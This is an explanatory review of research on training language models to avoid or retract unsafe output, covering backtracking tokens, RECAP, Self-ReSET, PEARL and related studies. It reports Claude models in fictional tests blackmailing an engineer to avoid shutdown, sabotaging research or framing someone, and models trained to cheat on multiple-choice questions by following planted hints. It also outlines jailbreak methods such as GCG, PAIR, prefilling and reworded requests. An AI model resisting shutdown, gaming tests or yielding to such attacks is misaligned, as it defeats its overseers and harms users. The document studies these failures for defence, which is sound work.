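The paper appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Its abstract there makes the same claims as the February 2026 version. No other group appears to have repeated the experiments or published a detailed critique. *Understanding and Enhancing Sequential Decision-Making and Alignment in Foundation Models* (2026), a dissertation from Virginia Tech, where Sel did this research, covers reasoning, planning, and text generation under safety requirements.

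The closest outside evidence concerns the older reset token. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) compares it with RECAP, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to recover from flawed reasoning using ordinary words. On DSLlama-8B, a model that reasons before it answers, RECAP did better on harmful requests, jailbreaks, needless refusals and mathematics. The reset token improved some results under attack, but it made the model considerably less safe against prefilling than ordinary reinforcement learning did. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the reset token had helped most against prefilling.

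That comparison suggests that results from small chat models may not carry over to models that reason at length, which Sel and colleagues didn't test. It doesn't count directly against the combined method, because the reset model was trained on supervised examples and preference pairs, without reinforcement learning on its own answers.

The models in the plain reinforcement learning (RL) baseline got no special practice at recovering from a violation. A fairer baseline would use RL to teach recovery in ordinary words, which would show whether the retraction tokens are necessary.

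### The missing measurements

The most direct test of the penalty would be to compare two training runs that differ only in whether it is used. This would require counting violations in the raw output, before the software deletes anything, and counting known patterns separately from new ones. The final attack success rate would be a poor measure. If a model corrects 94% of its violations, halving the share of answers that contain one, from 18% to 9%, lowers the final rate only from about 1.1% to 0.5%, a difference most tests would miss.

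Sel and colleagues also don't report how often known patterns came back in the rollouts during training, although the critic was already reading each rollout and marking violations. With a rule for what counts as a repeat, they could have recorded the number per thousand rollouts as training went on. If repeats were rare from the start, the penalty almost never applied. If they were common and then declined, reinforcement learning probably caused the decline, but only the paired runs could show whether the penalty contributed or the ordinary reward of −1 for leaving a violation in place was enough.

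The safety tests also did not measure the problem that motivated the method, which is that models sometimes produce offensive content in response to harmless requests. For example, a model might put an offensive comment in a long program or a sexist aside in an answer about leadership. In the published tests, either the user asks for something harmful or an attacker supplies the start of it. A suitable test would count unprovoked violations across thousands of ordinary requests, including programming tasks. It would have to be large partly because such violations are probably rare.

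The published attacks also do not include one aimed at the retraction tokens. Zhang and colleagues attacked their own reset token by searching for a string that kept the probability of a reset below about 0.7% at each step. Whenever the model wrote the harmful text and then reset anyway, they added that text to the attack's target and searched again. A version adapted to Sel and colleagues' method would have to suppress the delete commands in the same way, and results from ordinary GCG give little idea of how well it would work.

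No experiment leaves a kind of violation out of training and then tests for it. The ten categories in the breakdown overlap with the 18 that guided the writing of the training violations, so good results could come from training on each one. Developers could remove one category, such as finance, from both the supervised data and the reinforcement learning prompts, and compare the result with a model trained on everything. Fifty test cases would be too few, because a fall in resistance from 96% to 90% would mean only three more failures. Developers could also hold out a narrower pattern, for example by training on remarks that assume a leader is a man and testing on remarks that assume a nurse is a woman.

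## Does the training carry over to violations the model was not trained on?

Sel and colleagues claim little for the penalty beyond known patterns, writing that it helps the model avoid "errors that were explicitly addressed during the SFT phase". The penalty would be much more useful if it also prevented unlisted violations, which can differ from listed ones in several ways. A listed violation might be the sentence "He is smart and confident" in a supervised answer about good leaders.

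| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| The wording | "He is clever and self-assured", again about a leader |
| The topic, within the same category | An answer about surgery that assumes the surgeon is a man |
| The category | Dangerous medical advice |
| The attack | A string of gibberish in the request that makes the model write the sexist remark after all |
| The unsafe state | A long answer that drifts into a sexist argument, with no planted sentence |

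An unsafe state is a point in an answer from which the model is likely to go on to produce something harmful. A model can handle some kinds of unfamiliar cases and fail on others.

Let $p$ be the share of answers that contain a violation before training with the penalty, and $c$ the share of those violations that match a known pattern. If the penalty removes a fraction $k$ of the known violations and a fraction $s$ of the others, the share of answers with a violation becomes

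$$p' = p\,\big[c(1-k) + (1-c)(1-s)\big]$$

Suppose 10% of answers contain a violation, 30% of the violations are known, and the penalty removes 90% of the known ones. If the penalty has no effect on the others, 7.3% of answers still contain a violation. If it also removes half of the others, 3.8% do. The value of $c$ depends on what the critic counts as a match, and $s$ depends on what the model learns. $s$ could be negative, because GRPO can reward a new violation for scoring better than a heavily penalised known one.

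No published experiment measures $s$ for this penalty. The closest evidence comes from tests of related training methods under conditions that differed from training. Most of these tests measured unsafe final answers, which doesn't distinguish a model that avoids violations from one that makes and then corrects them.

### The argument against a fixed list

Zhang and colleagues, who developed Self-ReSET (a different group from the one that developed the reset token), object to fixed unsafe text because its coverage is narrow and a model's errors shift during training.

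Coverage depends partly on where the text comes from. A violation planted for BSAFE+ may be a passage that the model in training would hardly ever write, and the data may not include the mistakes the model does make. A large set of examples could widen the coverage, but adding more from the same instructions may mostly produce variations on the same kinds of harm.

The shift during training follows from the formula. In the example where the penalty affects only known violations, their share of all violations falls from 30% to about 4%. Further training with the same list can then remove few of the remaining violations, because the list missed almost all of them.

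This objection depends on $s$ being small, meaning that the model learns little from the list that applies more generally. Two methods for reasoning models provide evidence on this. RECAP trains a model to recover from a fixed set of unsafe openings taken from another model, while Self-ReSET keeps collecting new openings from the model being trained.

### Recovering from the model's own failures

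Self-ReSET starts with ordinary reinforcement learning on 3,000 requests, half of them harmful. After the model answers, a guard model called Qwen3Guard-Stream labels each token of the reasoning as safe, controversial or unsafe, taking into account all the text before it. If two tokens in a row are labelled controversial or unsafe, the software treats the reasoning as a failure and stores the request and the reasoning up to the earliest such token in a buffer.

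The buffer holds 256 entries. Once it is full, each new entry replaces the oldest one ("first-in, first-out"), so the stored failures stay close to what the model currently writes.

Training then restarts from the stored text. The model continues the unsafe reasoning and gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is safe and 0 if not. On harmless requests, a refusal also gets 0. The software uses stored failures whenever there are any, and ordinary requests otherwise. It doesn't store failures from restarted attempts, so errors don't build on earlier ones. The algorithm is DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups in which every rollout gets the same reward.

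In one published example, the user requests an Italian puzzle whose solution is a way to fool a breathalyser. The original model worked out a method and described it. The model trained with Self-ReSET first called the request "a bit concerning", then speculated that the user might be a student curious about countermeasures, but changed course and refused.

The stored reasoning serves only as context, like the violation in the supervised stage of backtracking, so restarting from it trains the model to correct unsafe reasoning. Only the ordinary requests can directly train the model not to start reasoning unsafely.

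Zhang and colleagues compared their method with DAPO alone ("plain RL") and with RECAP on three models: Qwen3-8B and two that learnt to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. WildJailbreak disguises harmful requests as harmless or complicated ones, and Fortress consists of adversarial requests written by experts on security and public safety. H-CoT supplies reasoning that introduces the harmful intent gradually, in steps that make the request seem less serious. The table shows the share of safe answers.

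| Test and model | Original model | Plain RL | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, DeepSeek Qwen-7B | 48.1% | 70.5% | 74.9% | 91.3% |
| WildJailbreak, DeepSeek Llama-8B | 48.8% | 87.8% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| WildJailbreak, Qwen3-8B | 56.0% | 82.8% | 80.2% | 95.1% |
| Fortress, DeepSeek Qwen-7B | 49.6% | 66.4% | 69.5% | 82.4% |
| Fortress, DeepSeek Llama-8B | 48.0% | 74.2% | 81.5% | 87.7% |
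| Fortress, Qwen3-8B | 48.9% | 62.7% | 62.5% | 77.2% |
| H-CoT, DeepSeek Qwen-7B | 0% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| H-CoT, DeepSeek Llama-8B | 0% | 1.0% | 10.5% | 37.0% |

WildJailbreak and Fortress mainly test new attacks. Some of the training requests came from the WildJailbreak collection, but their purpose was plain, whereas the test requests were worded to disguise it. Self-ReSET beat plain RL on both tests with all three models. RECAP improved on plain RL with the two DeepSeek models but made no clear difference with Qwen3-8B. It scored 2.6 points below plain RL there on WildJailbreak, which could be chance because the test had 250 requests.

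H-CoT comes closest to testing a new unsafe state. Its reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1, and the point where it turns harmful is hard to spot, whereas the buffer contains text that a guard model had flagged. Self-ReSET did far better than RECAP on this test, but the two models trained with it still gave unsafe answers in 63% and 76.5% of cases. So training on a model's own failures carried over only partly to this disguised reasoning.

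The researchers also made the models continue unsafe reasoning of different lengths, collected on WildJailbreak. With 50 tokens of it, Qwen3-8B recovered 87.7% of the time after Self-ReSET, 60.4% after RECAP and 56.6% after plain RL. With the full unsafe reasoning, it recovered 81.1% of the time after Self-ReSET and 40.6% after both RECAP and plain RL. The recovery rate of the smaller DeepSeek Qwen-7B after Self-ReSET fell more sharply as the unsafe text grew longer, from 74.8% to 39.7%.

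These results support the objection to a fixed list, but they don't show which difference between the methods matters. Self-ReSET uses the model's own text, refreshes it during training, cuts it where the harm begins and replays it whenever possible. RECAP differs on all four points. Testing Self-ReSET with a frozen buffer would show how much the refreshing contributes, but the researchers don't report such a test.

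The buffer also leaves out failures that the guard model can't recognise, so the model being trained gets no practice at recovering from them. Across 2,935 pieces of unfinished reasoning, GPT-4o agreed with 94% of the guard's unsafe flags, but the guard missed about a third of the pieces that GPT-4o judged unsafe.

Self-ReSET does not penalise listed violations, so it bears only indirectly on the penalty for known patterns. It does suggest that a list from the supervised stage will go out of date. Developers could add each new kind of violation that the critic finds in the rollouts, which would stop $c$ from falling towards zero. They should be slower to delete old entries than Self-ReSET is, because a penalty is also supposed to stop old mistakes from coming back, whereas practice at recovery should match the model's current mistakes.

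### What fixed unsafe text can teach

The case for RECAP looks stronger in its developers' own paper, *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*. They prepared all the flawed openings before reinforcement learning began. For harmful requests, DSQwen-7B, a model with weak safety training, wrote five versions of its reasoning, and the developers kept one that a safety classifier judged unsafe. For harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), they used reasoning that leads to a needless refusal. Half of these requests came with a flawed opening of 500 words. The model had to continue from the opening and earned a high reward only if it changed course. As in Self-ReSET, the update applied only to the text after the opening.

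The training carried over to several conditions it had not included. The table gives the share of safe answers for DSLlama-8B, the DeepSeek Llama model also used in the Self-ReSET tests.

| Test | What is new | Plain RL | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, with unsafe reasoning by DSQwen-1.5B | Unsafe state | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| WildJailbreak | Attack (a disguised request) | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| CodeAttack, list version | Attack (a request posed as code to complete) | 57.1% | 81.9% |
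| ReNeLLM | Attack (a reworded request inside a harmless scenario) | 61.2% | 84.0% |
| GCG | Attack (an adversarial string) | 71.0% | 88.1% |

In the first test, the unsafe reasoning came from a smaller model related to the one that wrote the training openings, so it was only moderately new. The other four tests supplied no reasoning, and the gain on them shows that practice with unsafe text from another model can help a model when it has to start its own reasoning under an unfamiliar attack.

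The source of the borrowed text seems to matter little. The developers trained Qwen3-4B once with openings by DSQwen-7B and once with openings by Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from another family. The safe rates on WildJailbreak were 90.7% and 89.9% respectively, compared with 80.7% for plain RL. These results suggest that unsafe text can be useful without resembling the model's own mistakes, although text that resembled them might have worked better.

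The opening text has to be unsafe. When the developers supplied safe openings instead, the model did worse than with plain RL, probably because it could earn the reward by continuing in the same way and never had to correct anything.

RECAP raised Qwen3-4B's score on WildJailbreak by about ten points in its developers' tests, but it gave Qwen3-8B no gain in tests by Zhang and colleagues. They suggest that fixed unsafe text helps less as models get better at reasoning. But they had to write their own version of RECAP because its code was not yet public, and they used different training requests, a different judge and a simpler reward. The reward alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because RECAP still raised DSLlama-8B's safe rate on WildJailbreak from 72.9% to 82.2% when its developers used a similar yes-or-no safety reward. Until someone runs RECAP and Self-ReSET from their original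 code on the same model, RECAP's weak result on Qwen3-8B deserves less trust than Self-ReSET's 12.3-point gain over plain RL, which doesn't depend on the reproduction.

RECAP is the best evidence that a fixed collection can teach something general, which is encouraging for training against known patterns. However, RECAP teaches the model to correct itself, whereas the penalty is meant to make the violation itself less likely. On WildJailbreak, with no reasoning supplied, the RECAP-trained model stopped to reconsider in 74.2% of cases, compared with 43.9% after plain RL.

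Another RECAP experiment suggests that a model can learn to recover from an unsafe opening without learning to start safely. The model was less safe when every harmful request in training came with an unsafe opening than when half of them did. The developers think this is because it had no chance to learn how to start safely on its own. Every BSAFE+ example likewise contains a planted violation, so the model has to practise starting safely during the reinforcement learning stage.

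### Rewording the request

A violation can also return when someone asks for it in different words. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) tested this with natural prompts in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* They started with 100 harmful questions from a public benchmark, ten in each of ten categories, and produced about 1,000 related questions for each original question.

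The new questions came from two methods. In one, GPT-4o paraphrased the original questions. In the other, called ReG-QA, a model without safety training wrote up to 100 answers to each original question, and GPT-4o then wrote ten questions that would lead to each harmful answer. These questions contained details from the answers, but nobody had told GPT-4o to evade a safety measure or selected the questions for their success at doing so. GPT-4o refused the original questions but wrote similar ones when given the harmful answers, which was itself a gap in its training.

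GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to at least one paraphrase for 41% of the original questions, and to at least one ReG-QA question for 82%. A paraphrase or ReG-QA question counted only if GPT-4 answered it harmfully in at least three of four attempts. In a separate test, GPT-4o answered none of the original questions harmfully when it always chose its most probable next token. Given 1,000 ReG-QA questions for each original question, it answered at least one harmfully for 89% of the originals.

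That last figure makes the safety training look more brittle than it was. On average, about 36 of the 1,000 versions of each original question succeeded, so GPT-4o responded safely to more than 96% of them. At least 100 versions worked for only 8% of the original questions. The training had carried over to most versions, but an attacker who can try a thousand of them needs only one to work.

The results by category suggest that added detail matters more than rewording. Paraphrases got GPT-4 to answer one of the ten questions about physical harm, while ReG-QA questions succeeded on all ten. For disinformation, the figures were one and three. The exact numbers mean little with so few questions per category, but the jump for physical harm is unlikely to be due to chance. In a test with GPT-3.5, the attack succeeded less often as the new questions came closer in meaning to the original.

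These results cover only new wording and, for ReG-QA, new topics close to the original one. The companies don't publish their training data, so the researchers inferred that the newer models had trained on the original questions from how reliably the models refused them. The models tested are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

The experiment is only partly relevant to the penalty, because it varies the user's questions and the penalty applies to the model's answers. A critic that reads the answer can recognise a known violation however the user phrased the request. But if the model refuses the standard questions, there are no violations to penalise. Addepalli and colleagues suggest using their questions as additional training data. These questions could make the penalty more useful because they elicit rare violations without an artificial attack.

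### Fresh answers and new attacks

Sel and colleagues' models resisted GCG and decoding attacks that were absent from their training, including a version of GCG that also suppresses the retraction tokens. Evidence from other work is mixed on whether reinforcement learning on the model's own answers explains such results.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for a model to learn from itself. In one, the model wrote safe answers under an instruction to refuse harmful requests, and the researchers used these as fixed examples for supervised training. In the other, called OPSA, the model kept writing new answers during training, and a frozen copy of the model that could see a safety instruction supplied target probabilities for each token of those answers. Both methods used requests from the same collection.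 The table shows the attack success rates.

| Attack and model | Fixed answers | Fresh answers (OPSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, DeepSeek Llama-8B | 8.2% | 0.4% |
| Prefilling, Qwen3-8B | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreaks written by people, DeepSeek Llama-8B | 10.8% | 20.9% |
| Jailbreaks written by people, Qwen3-8B | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| PAIR, DeepSeek Llama-8B | 18.0% | 20.5% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 12.8% |

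PAIR uses a second model to repeatedly revise a harmful request in response to the target's answers. Learning from fresh answers helped against prefilling on all five models but made three of them more vulnerable to PAIR. Fu and colleagues explain the strong result on prefilling by noting that the frozen copy mostly corrected the first tokens of an answer, which is where a prefilling attack intervenes. The training may have carried over to attacks that exploit the same weakness, but much less to an attacker who looks for a different one. The two versions also used different loss functions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fresh answers.

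In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found a more consistent advantage for reinforcement learning. They trained a small Qwen model to reason about safety, with separate rewards for safe answers to harmful requests and useful answers to harmless ones. It resisted both the GCG and PAIR attacks better than models that learnt to reason from supervised examples. This may be partly because its training included adversarial requests aimed at its own weaknesses.

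Neither study penalised a list of known violations. Another reason for caution is that AutoDAN succeeded against models trained to reset. A new attack can prevent the correction or make a violation likely in a context where the penalty never applied. A lower rate of known violations on ordinary requests would therefore be weak evidence that the model is safe under attack.

### Training on reasons

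Penalising a violation shows the model which answer scored badly, but not why. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested whether explanations help training carry over to new situations. They worked on a problem they had found in Claude models. In fictional scenarios, a model acting on its own sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

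The first experiment used generated scenarios, very similar to the test, in which an AI system could reach its goal by unethical means. The training data kept only transcripts in which the system didn't do so. Supervised training on about 10,000 of these lowered Claude Sonnet 4's rate of harmful actions only from 22% to 15%.

The researchers then generated new answers by giving the model extra instructions, for instance to be transparent and to respect established rules, and removed these instructions before training. In the new transcripts, the model was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons for turning down the temptation. Training on them cut the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%.

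Training on a very different dataset of 3 million tokens, about 28 times smaller, produced the same improvement. In this dataset, the user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. For example, the user might be able to reach a reasonable goal by evading oversight. The dataset contained thoughtful replies to such questions, but no examples of an AI system itself resisting the temptation to act badly.

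The benefit came mostly from the quality of the replies, and the unfamiliar setting alone was not enough to produce it. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of its constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. When the researchers left out this step, the rate of harmful actions fell only from 22% to 19%.

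Training on scenarios close to the test also carried over poorly. It reduced harmful actions in similar scenarios but not in a broader automated audit, where the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included scenarios like those in the test, hardly ever blackmailed anyone. But in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on scenarios like the test. These two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

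Variety also helped during reinforcement learning. The researchers left the users' requests in ordinary chats unchanged, but added descriptions of software tools, which the model didn't need, and more varied background instructions. Mixing these versions into the training made the model improve faster on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests, although none of the added material concerned such behaviour.

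It is uncertain how much of this applies to known patterns. Kutasov and colleagues mostly compared sets of good examples, not penalties, and they studied an AI agent's decisions rather than offensive sentences in an answer. They also consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak. A penalty on known patterns would suit such a problem, but it looks less suitable where the listed violations result from a wider tendency, such as assuming that people in authority are men.

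With backtracking, developers could train the model to add a short explanation after the retraction signal, for example that nothing in the question indicated the leader's gender, and have the software hide the explanation from the user. The same explanation would apply to questions about surgeons and judges, so it might raise $s$ where a bare correction does not. No one has tested this with backtracking.

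Kutasov and colleagues also warn that training close to a test can make the test worse at detecting a problem while leaving most of the problem in place. Penalising a list of violations could likewise give false reassurance to developers who measure success by counting the violations on that list. Holding out some violations from both the critic's list and the training data would guard against this.

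## Does the suppression survive further training?

Developers usually keep training a model after they suppress a fault, for example on mathematics, and customers may fine-tune it on their own data. Anyone who downloads the model can also train it on the behaviour that the developers suppressed.

A very low violation rate gives only limited protection against this. Suppose training has cut the probability of "man" after "A good leader is a" from 20% to 1%, which lowers the word's logit by about 3.2 relative to the alternatives. Cutting the probability again to 0.1% lowers the logit by only another 2.3. If someone now trains the model on the sexist sentence, each step raises the logit by almost the full step size, because the ordinary loss has its largest gradient when the target token is improbable. On this simple account, making a violation ten times rarer delays its return by only a fixed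 number of steps.

Real models share parameters across many situations, so the way developers suppress a behaviour could still affect how long the suppression lasts. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest controlled comparison of supervised correction and reinforcement learning for suppressing a behaviour developers have already identified.

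### Two models trained to misbehave

He and colleagues first trained models that each had a known fault. One model was trained to cheat on multiple-choice questions. They took 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions, and added a hint to 80% of them that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong option. The hint might be a claim that a Stanford professor favours (E), or code that appears to come from an automatic grader. In the training answers to these questions, the reasoning mentions the hint partway through, returns to the problem and ends with the hinted option.

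The researchers measured cheating by giving each model 200 new questions, each with and without a hint. The exploit rate is how often the model switches to the planted option when given the hint, among questions it answers correctly without the hint. Training raised this rate from 26.1% to 70.3% in GPT-OSS-20B and from 19.8% to 71.9% in the smaller Qwen3-4B. The original models were already fairly easy to mislead, so a rate below these starting points means the model cheats less than it did originally.

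For the other fault, He and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 programming requests answered with subtly insecure code. Earlier research had found that such training also makes a model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. For instance, when a user writes "Hey, I feel bored", the model may suggest taking expired medicines. They sampled 100 answers to each of eight open questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fit human values. Answers scoring below 30 counted as misaligned. The trained model gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time, compared with about 1.5% for the original model.

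The cheating is triggered by a visible hint, so developers can write examples that include a hint but don't use it in the answer. The insecure-code model's harmful answers have no such trigger, so to correct the model, the researchers used 500 general requests, many of them for advice, with safe answers written by Claude Opus 4.6.

### How the researchers tried to suppress the faults

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used the corrected examples. For the cheating model, these were 1,000 questions with hints, each followed by sound reasoning and the right answer.

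Prefix-SFT is similar to the supervised stage of backtracking, but without deletion. The researchers cut off one of the cheating model's answers at a random point, then added a fixed sentence beginning "On reflection, I should not continue down that path" and the correct reasoning and answer. They computed the loss only on the added text.

Gradient ascent is one candidate for a direct penalty on known violations. The researchers applied it to the cheating answers by reversing the loss, and combined it with normal training on questions without hints to preserve the model's other abilities.

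In the GRPO runs, the model answered each question four times. The right answer received a reward of +1, the planted option −1 and any other answer −0.2. Because the planted option scored lower than any other mistake, the reward in effect penalised a known pattern. Some runs began with one pass of supervised training (an SFT start), and these most closely match the two-stage method.

The researchers' own method, prefix-expanded adversarial reinforcement learning (PEARL), adds unsafe starting points to GRPO. Before training, they sampled 50 answers to each question from the cheating model and stored those that ended in the planted option. During training, the model answers each question $x$ from three starting points:

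$$\mathcal{C}(x) = \{(x, \varnothing),\; (x, y_{<k_1}),\; (x, y_{<k_2})\}$$

Here $\varnothing$ means that the model starts from the beginning, and $y_{<k}$ is a stored answer cut off at a random point within its first 256 tokens. The model writes four continuations from each starting point. PEARL compares only continuations that share a starting point, so a recovery from a bad opening isn't compared with an easy answer written from the beginning. The update leaves out the stored text.

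The idea has precedents. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* started rollouts from another model's unsafe reasoning, and Self-ReSET, by Zhang and colleagues, starts them from the current model's own recent failures.

### The case for training on failures

PEARL, by He and colleagues, is based on an older argument about programs that learn by imitation. A program that copies a good driver sees few examples of a car drifting off the road, so it doesn't learn how to steer back. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) sets out how much this can harm the program's performance.

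Let $\epsilon$ be the learner's error rate in situations that the expert would reach, and $T$ the number of steps. The learner has $T$ chances to make its first error, and that error can spoil up to $T$ steps by taking it somewhere unfamiliar. The expected number of extra mistakes can therefore be as high as $T^2\epsilon$. If the learner instead has error rate $\epsilon$ in the situations that its own behaviour leads to, the limit is

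$$u\,T\,\epsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one error can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the limits are 10 extra mistakes and, if $u = 1$, only 0.1.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is to let the learner act, record what the expert would have done in each situation the learner reaches, add these examples to the data and train again. This helps only if the expert can recover from the learner's errors. If one error makes every later step fail, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears. Backtracking should help to keep $u$ small, because a short command can remove a bad passage from the answer.

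PEARL departs from this argument in that its starting points come from the faulty model, and a model that no longer cheats will rarely reach them on its own. He et al. argue that these starting points matter because retraining can push the model back towards them. This is a hypothesis about further training, and the theorem does not cover it.

### Suppressing the cheating

The table shows the exploit rate and the share of questions answered correctly when a hint is present, averaged over three runs for each suppression method.

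| Training | Exploit rate, GPT-OSS-20B | Correct with hint, GPT-OSS-20B | Exploit rate, Qwen3-4B | Correct with hint, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1% | 43.0% | 19.8% | 42.9% |
| Cheating model | 70.3% | 14.0% | 71.9% | 9.7% |
| SFT | 5.9% | 51.1% | 3.9% | 45.6% |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4% | 48.5% | 4.7% | 44.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 44.7% | 31.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 50.8% | 74.8% | 1.3% |
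| GRPO with SFT start | 7.2% | 48.6% | 1.3% | 41.6% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 55.4% | 1.6% | 48.1% |

On GPT-OSS-20B, GRPO was no better than SFT, and the small difference was within the variation between runs. Supervised examples that show exactly how to ignore a hint were apparently as effective as penalising the model for following one. PEARL reduced the cheating further and gave the most correct answers.

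Gradient ascent was too weak on GPT-OSS-20B, which still followed many hints, and too damaging to Qwen3-4B, which stopped choosing the planted option but hardly ever chose the right one either. This supports the earlier concern about reversing the loss.

A model might also learn to change its final letter while still reasoning towards the planted option. In a small check on 30 questions with hints, the cheating model reasoned towards the planted option in 33% of its correct answers. After any of the suppression methods, the figure was at most 7%.

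### When reinforcement learning needs a supervised start

Without SFT first, GRPO failed on Qwen3-4B. The model still followed most hints, and its accuracy on questions without hints fell from 46.8% to 25.1%.

He and colleagues attribute this to a lack of good answers to reinforce. Before suppression, the model correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions with hints. If that rate applied to every question, about two thirds of groups of four answers would contain no correct one. Starting with SFT made correct answers more common, and GRPO then cut the exploit rate to 1.3%.

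That explains why the cheating continued, but not why the model got worse at questions without hints. The reward of −0.2 for other wrong answers may be part of the reason. In a group with three planted answers and one other wrong answer, the other wrong answer has an advantage of 1.73, the same as a lone correct answer would have. GRPO can therefore reinforce a new mistake that earns a higher reward than the known one. He and colleagues left such answers out of PEARL's training to avoid this problem. As a result, PEARL and GRPO had different rewards on this test, and the unsafe starting points may not account for all of PEARL's lead.

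PEARL worked on Qwen3-4B without an SFT start. Adding one lowered the exploit rate from 1.6% to 0.9%, but also lowered accuracy without hints from 49.7% to 42.5%. On GPT-OSS-20B, an SFT start improved neither GRPO nor PEARL. An SFT start seems to help mainly when the model would otherwise produce too few good answers to learn from.

Backtracking is such a case. An untrained model would practically never write a deletion command with the right number of tokens, so the supervised stage first has to make successful retractions common enough for reinforcement learning to reward.

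### Retraining on the cheating

He et al. then trained the corrected models on the examples that had caused the cheating. The table gives the exploit rates for GPT-OSS-20B. Neither reinforcement learning method began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

| Training | Before retraining | After 500 examples | After 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% |
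| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% |

Only PEARL, which combines unsafe openings with reinforcement learning, slowed the return of the cheating during further training. The suppression from Prefix-SFT, which uses the openings alone, and from GRPO, which uses reinforcement learning alone, lasted no longer than that from ordinary SFT. But PEARL generated up to three times as many rollouts as GRPO, and the researchers didn't repeat this test with equal numbers.

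PEARL's protection was still limited. Retraining on 2,000 examples, at 128 per update, took only about 16 updates, whereas creating the cheating model took about 190 smaller ones. Even this short retraining raised PEARL's exploit rate by about 20 percentage points.

The ranking changed on Qwen3-4B. PEARL and SFT both had exploit rates of about 7.5% after 500 examples, but after 2,000 the SFT model had the lower rate. He and colleagues suggest that SFT's suppression lasted longer because its examples dealt directly with the hints. But GPT-OSS-20B was trained on the same examples and showed no such benefit, so the model's size or design probably matters too.

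Training on unrelated material also brought some cheating back. After 6,000 examples of mathematics and programming, the exploit rate on GPT-OSS-20B roughly doubled with every method tested, to 11.1% for SFT, 12.4% for GRPO and 4.1% for PEARL. On Qwen3-4B, all three ended between 4.0% and 5.2%, including the failed GRPO model, which fell from 74.8% to 5.2%. The unrelated training evidently removed most of the cheating from this smaller model, so its results are weak evidence of how well the suppression lasts.

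### Retraining on insecure code

The results for the insecure-code model depend heavily on whether SFT preceded reinforcement learning. The main GRPO and PEARL results in He et al. come from runs that began with SFT, but some of the additional experiments omit it. The table shows the share of GPT-OSS-20B's answers that were misaligned before and after retraining on insecure code.

| Training | SFT start | Before retraining | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
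|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | No | 1.45% | 13.31% | 26.52% |
| SFT | Not applicable | 3.83% | 7.21% | 14.82% |
| Prefix-SFT | No | 1.56% | 5.12% | 12.54% |
| GRPO | Yes | 3.15% | 4.30% | 6.28% |
| PEARL | Yes | 1.02% | 1.15% | 1.67% |
| GRPO, 8 rollouts per request | No | 0.25% | 0.38% | 3.22% |
| GRPO, 24 rollouts per request | No | 0.50% | 0.25% | 1.50% |
| PEARL, 24 rollouts per request | No | 0.13% | 0.00% | 0.12% |

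Reinforcement learning made the suppression much more durable here. Before retraining, GRPO with an SFT start was only slightly better than SFT alone. After retraining on 18,000 examples, it gave less than half as many misaligned answers as SFT alone. Prefix-SFT did little better than SFT by then, although it had learnt from the same kind of unsafe openings as PEARL. This is the most encouraging result for following supervised correction with reinforcement learning, though the advantage may show up only after further training.

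On this task, GRPO and PEARL both left fewer misaligned answers without the SFT start, before and after retraining. Only about 6 in 50 of the faulty model's answers to the suppression requests were bad enough to store, so reinforcement learning had plenty of acceptable answers to reward from the beginning.

PEARL's lead comes partly from using more rollouts. Tripling the number of rollouts in GRPO cut its final rate of misaligned answers from 3.22% to 1.50%, which closed over half of the gap. The remaining gap is between about 12 misaligned answers out of 800 for GRPO and one for PEARL. For this comparison, He et al. do not report how much results varied between runs.

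Using two stored openings per request worked best with eight continuations from each. With four continuations from each, using two openings made the suppression less durable than using one, probably because small groups give a noisier estimate of which continuations are better.

GPT-4o-mini both rewarded the models and judged the results, so the models might have learnt to score well with that judge in particular. However, PEARL's suppression also lasted longest under three other judges. Among the versions that started with SFT, PEARL also gave the fewest misaligned answers on 48 questions not used in training, with 2.0% after 18,000 examples, compared with 5.9% for GRPO and 10.4% for SFT.

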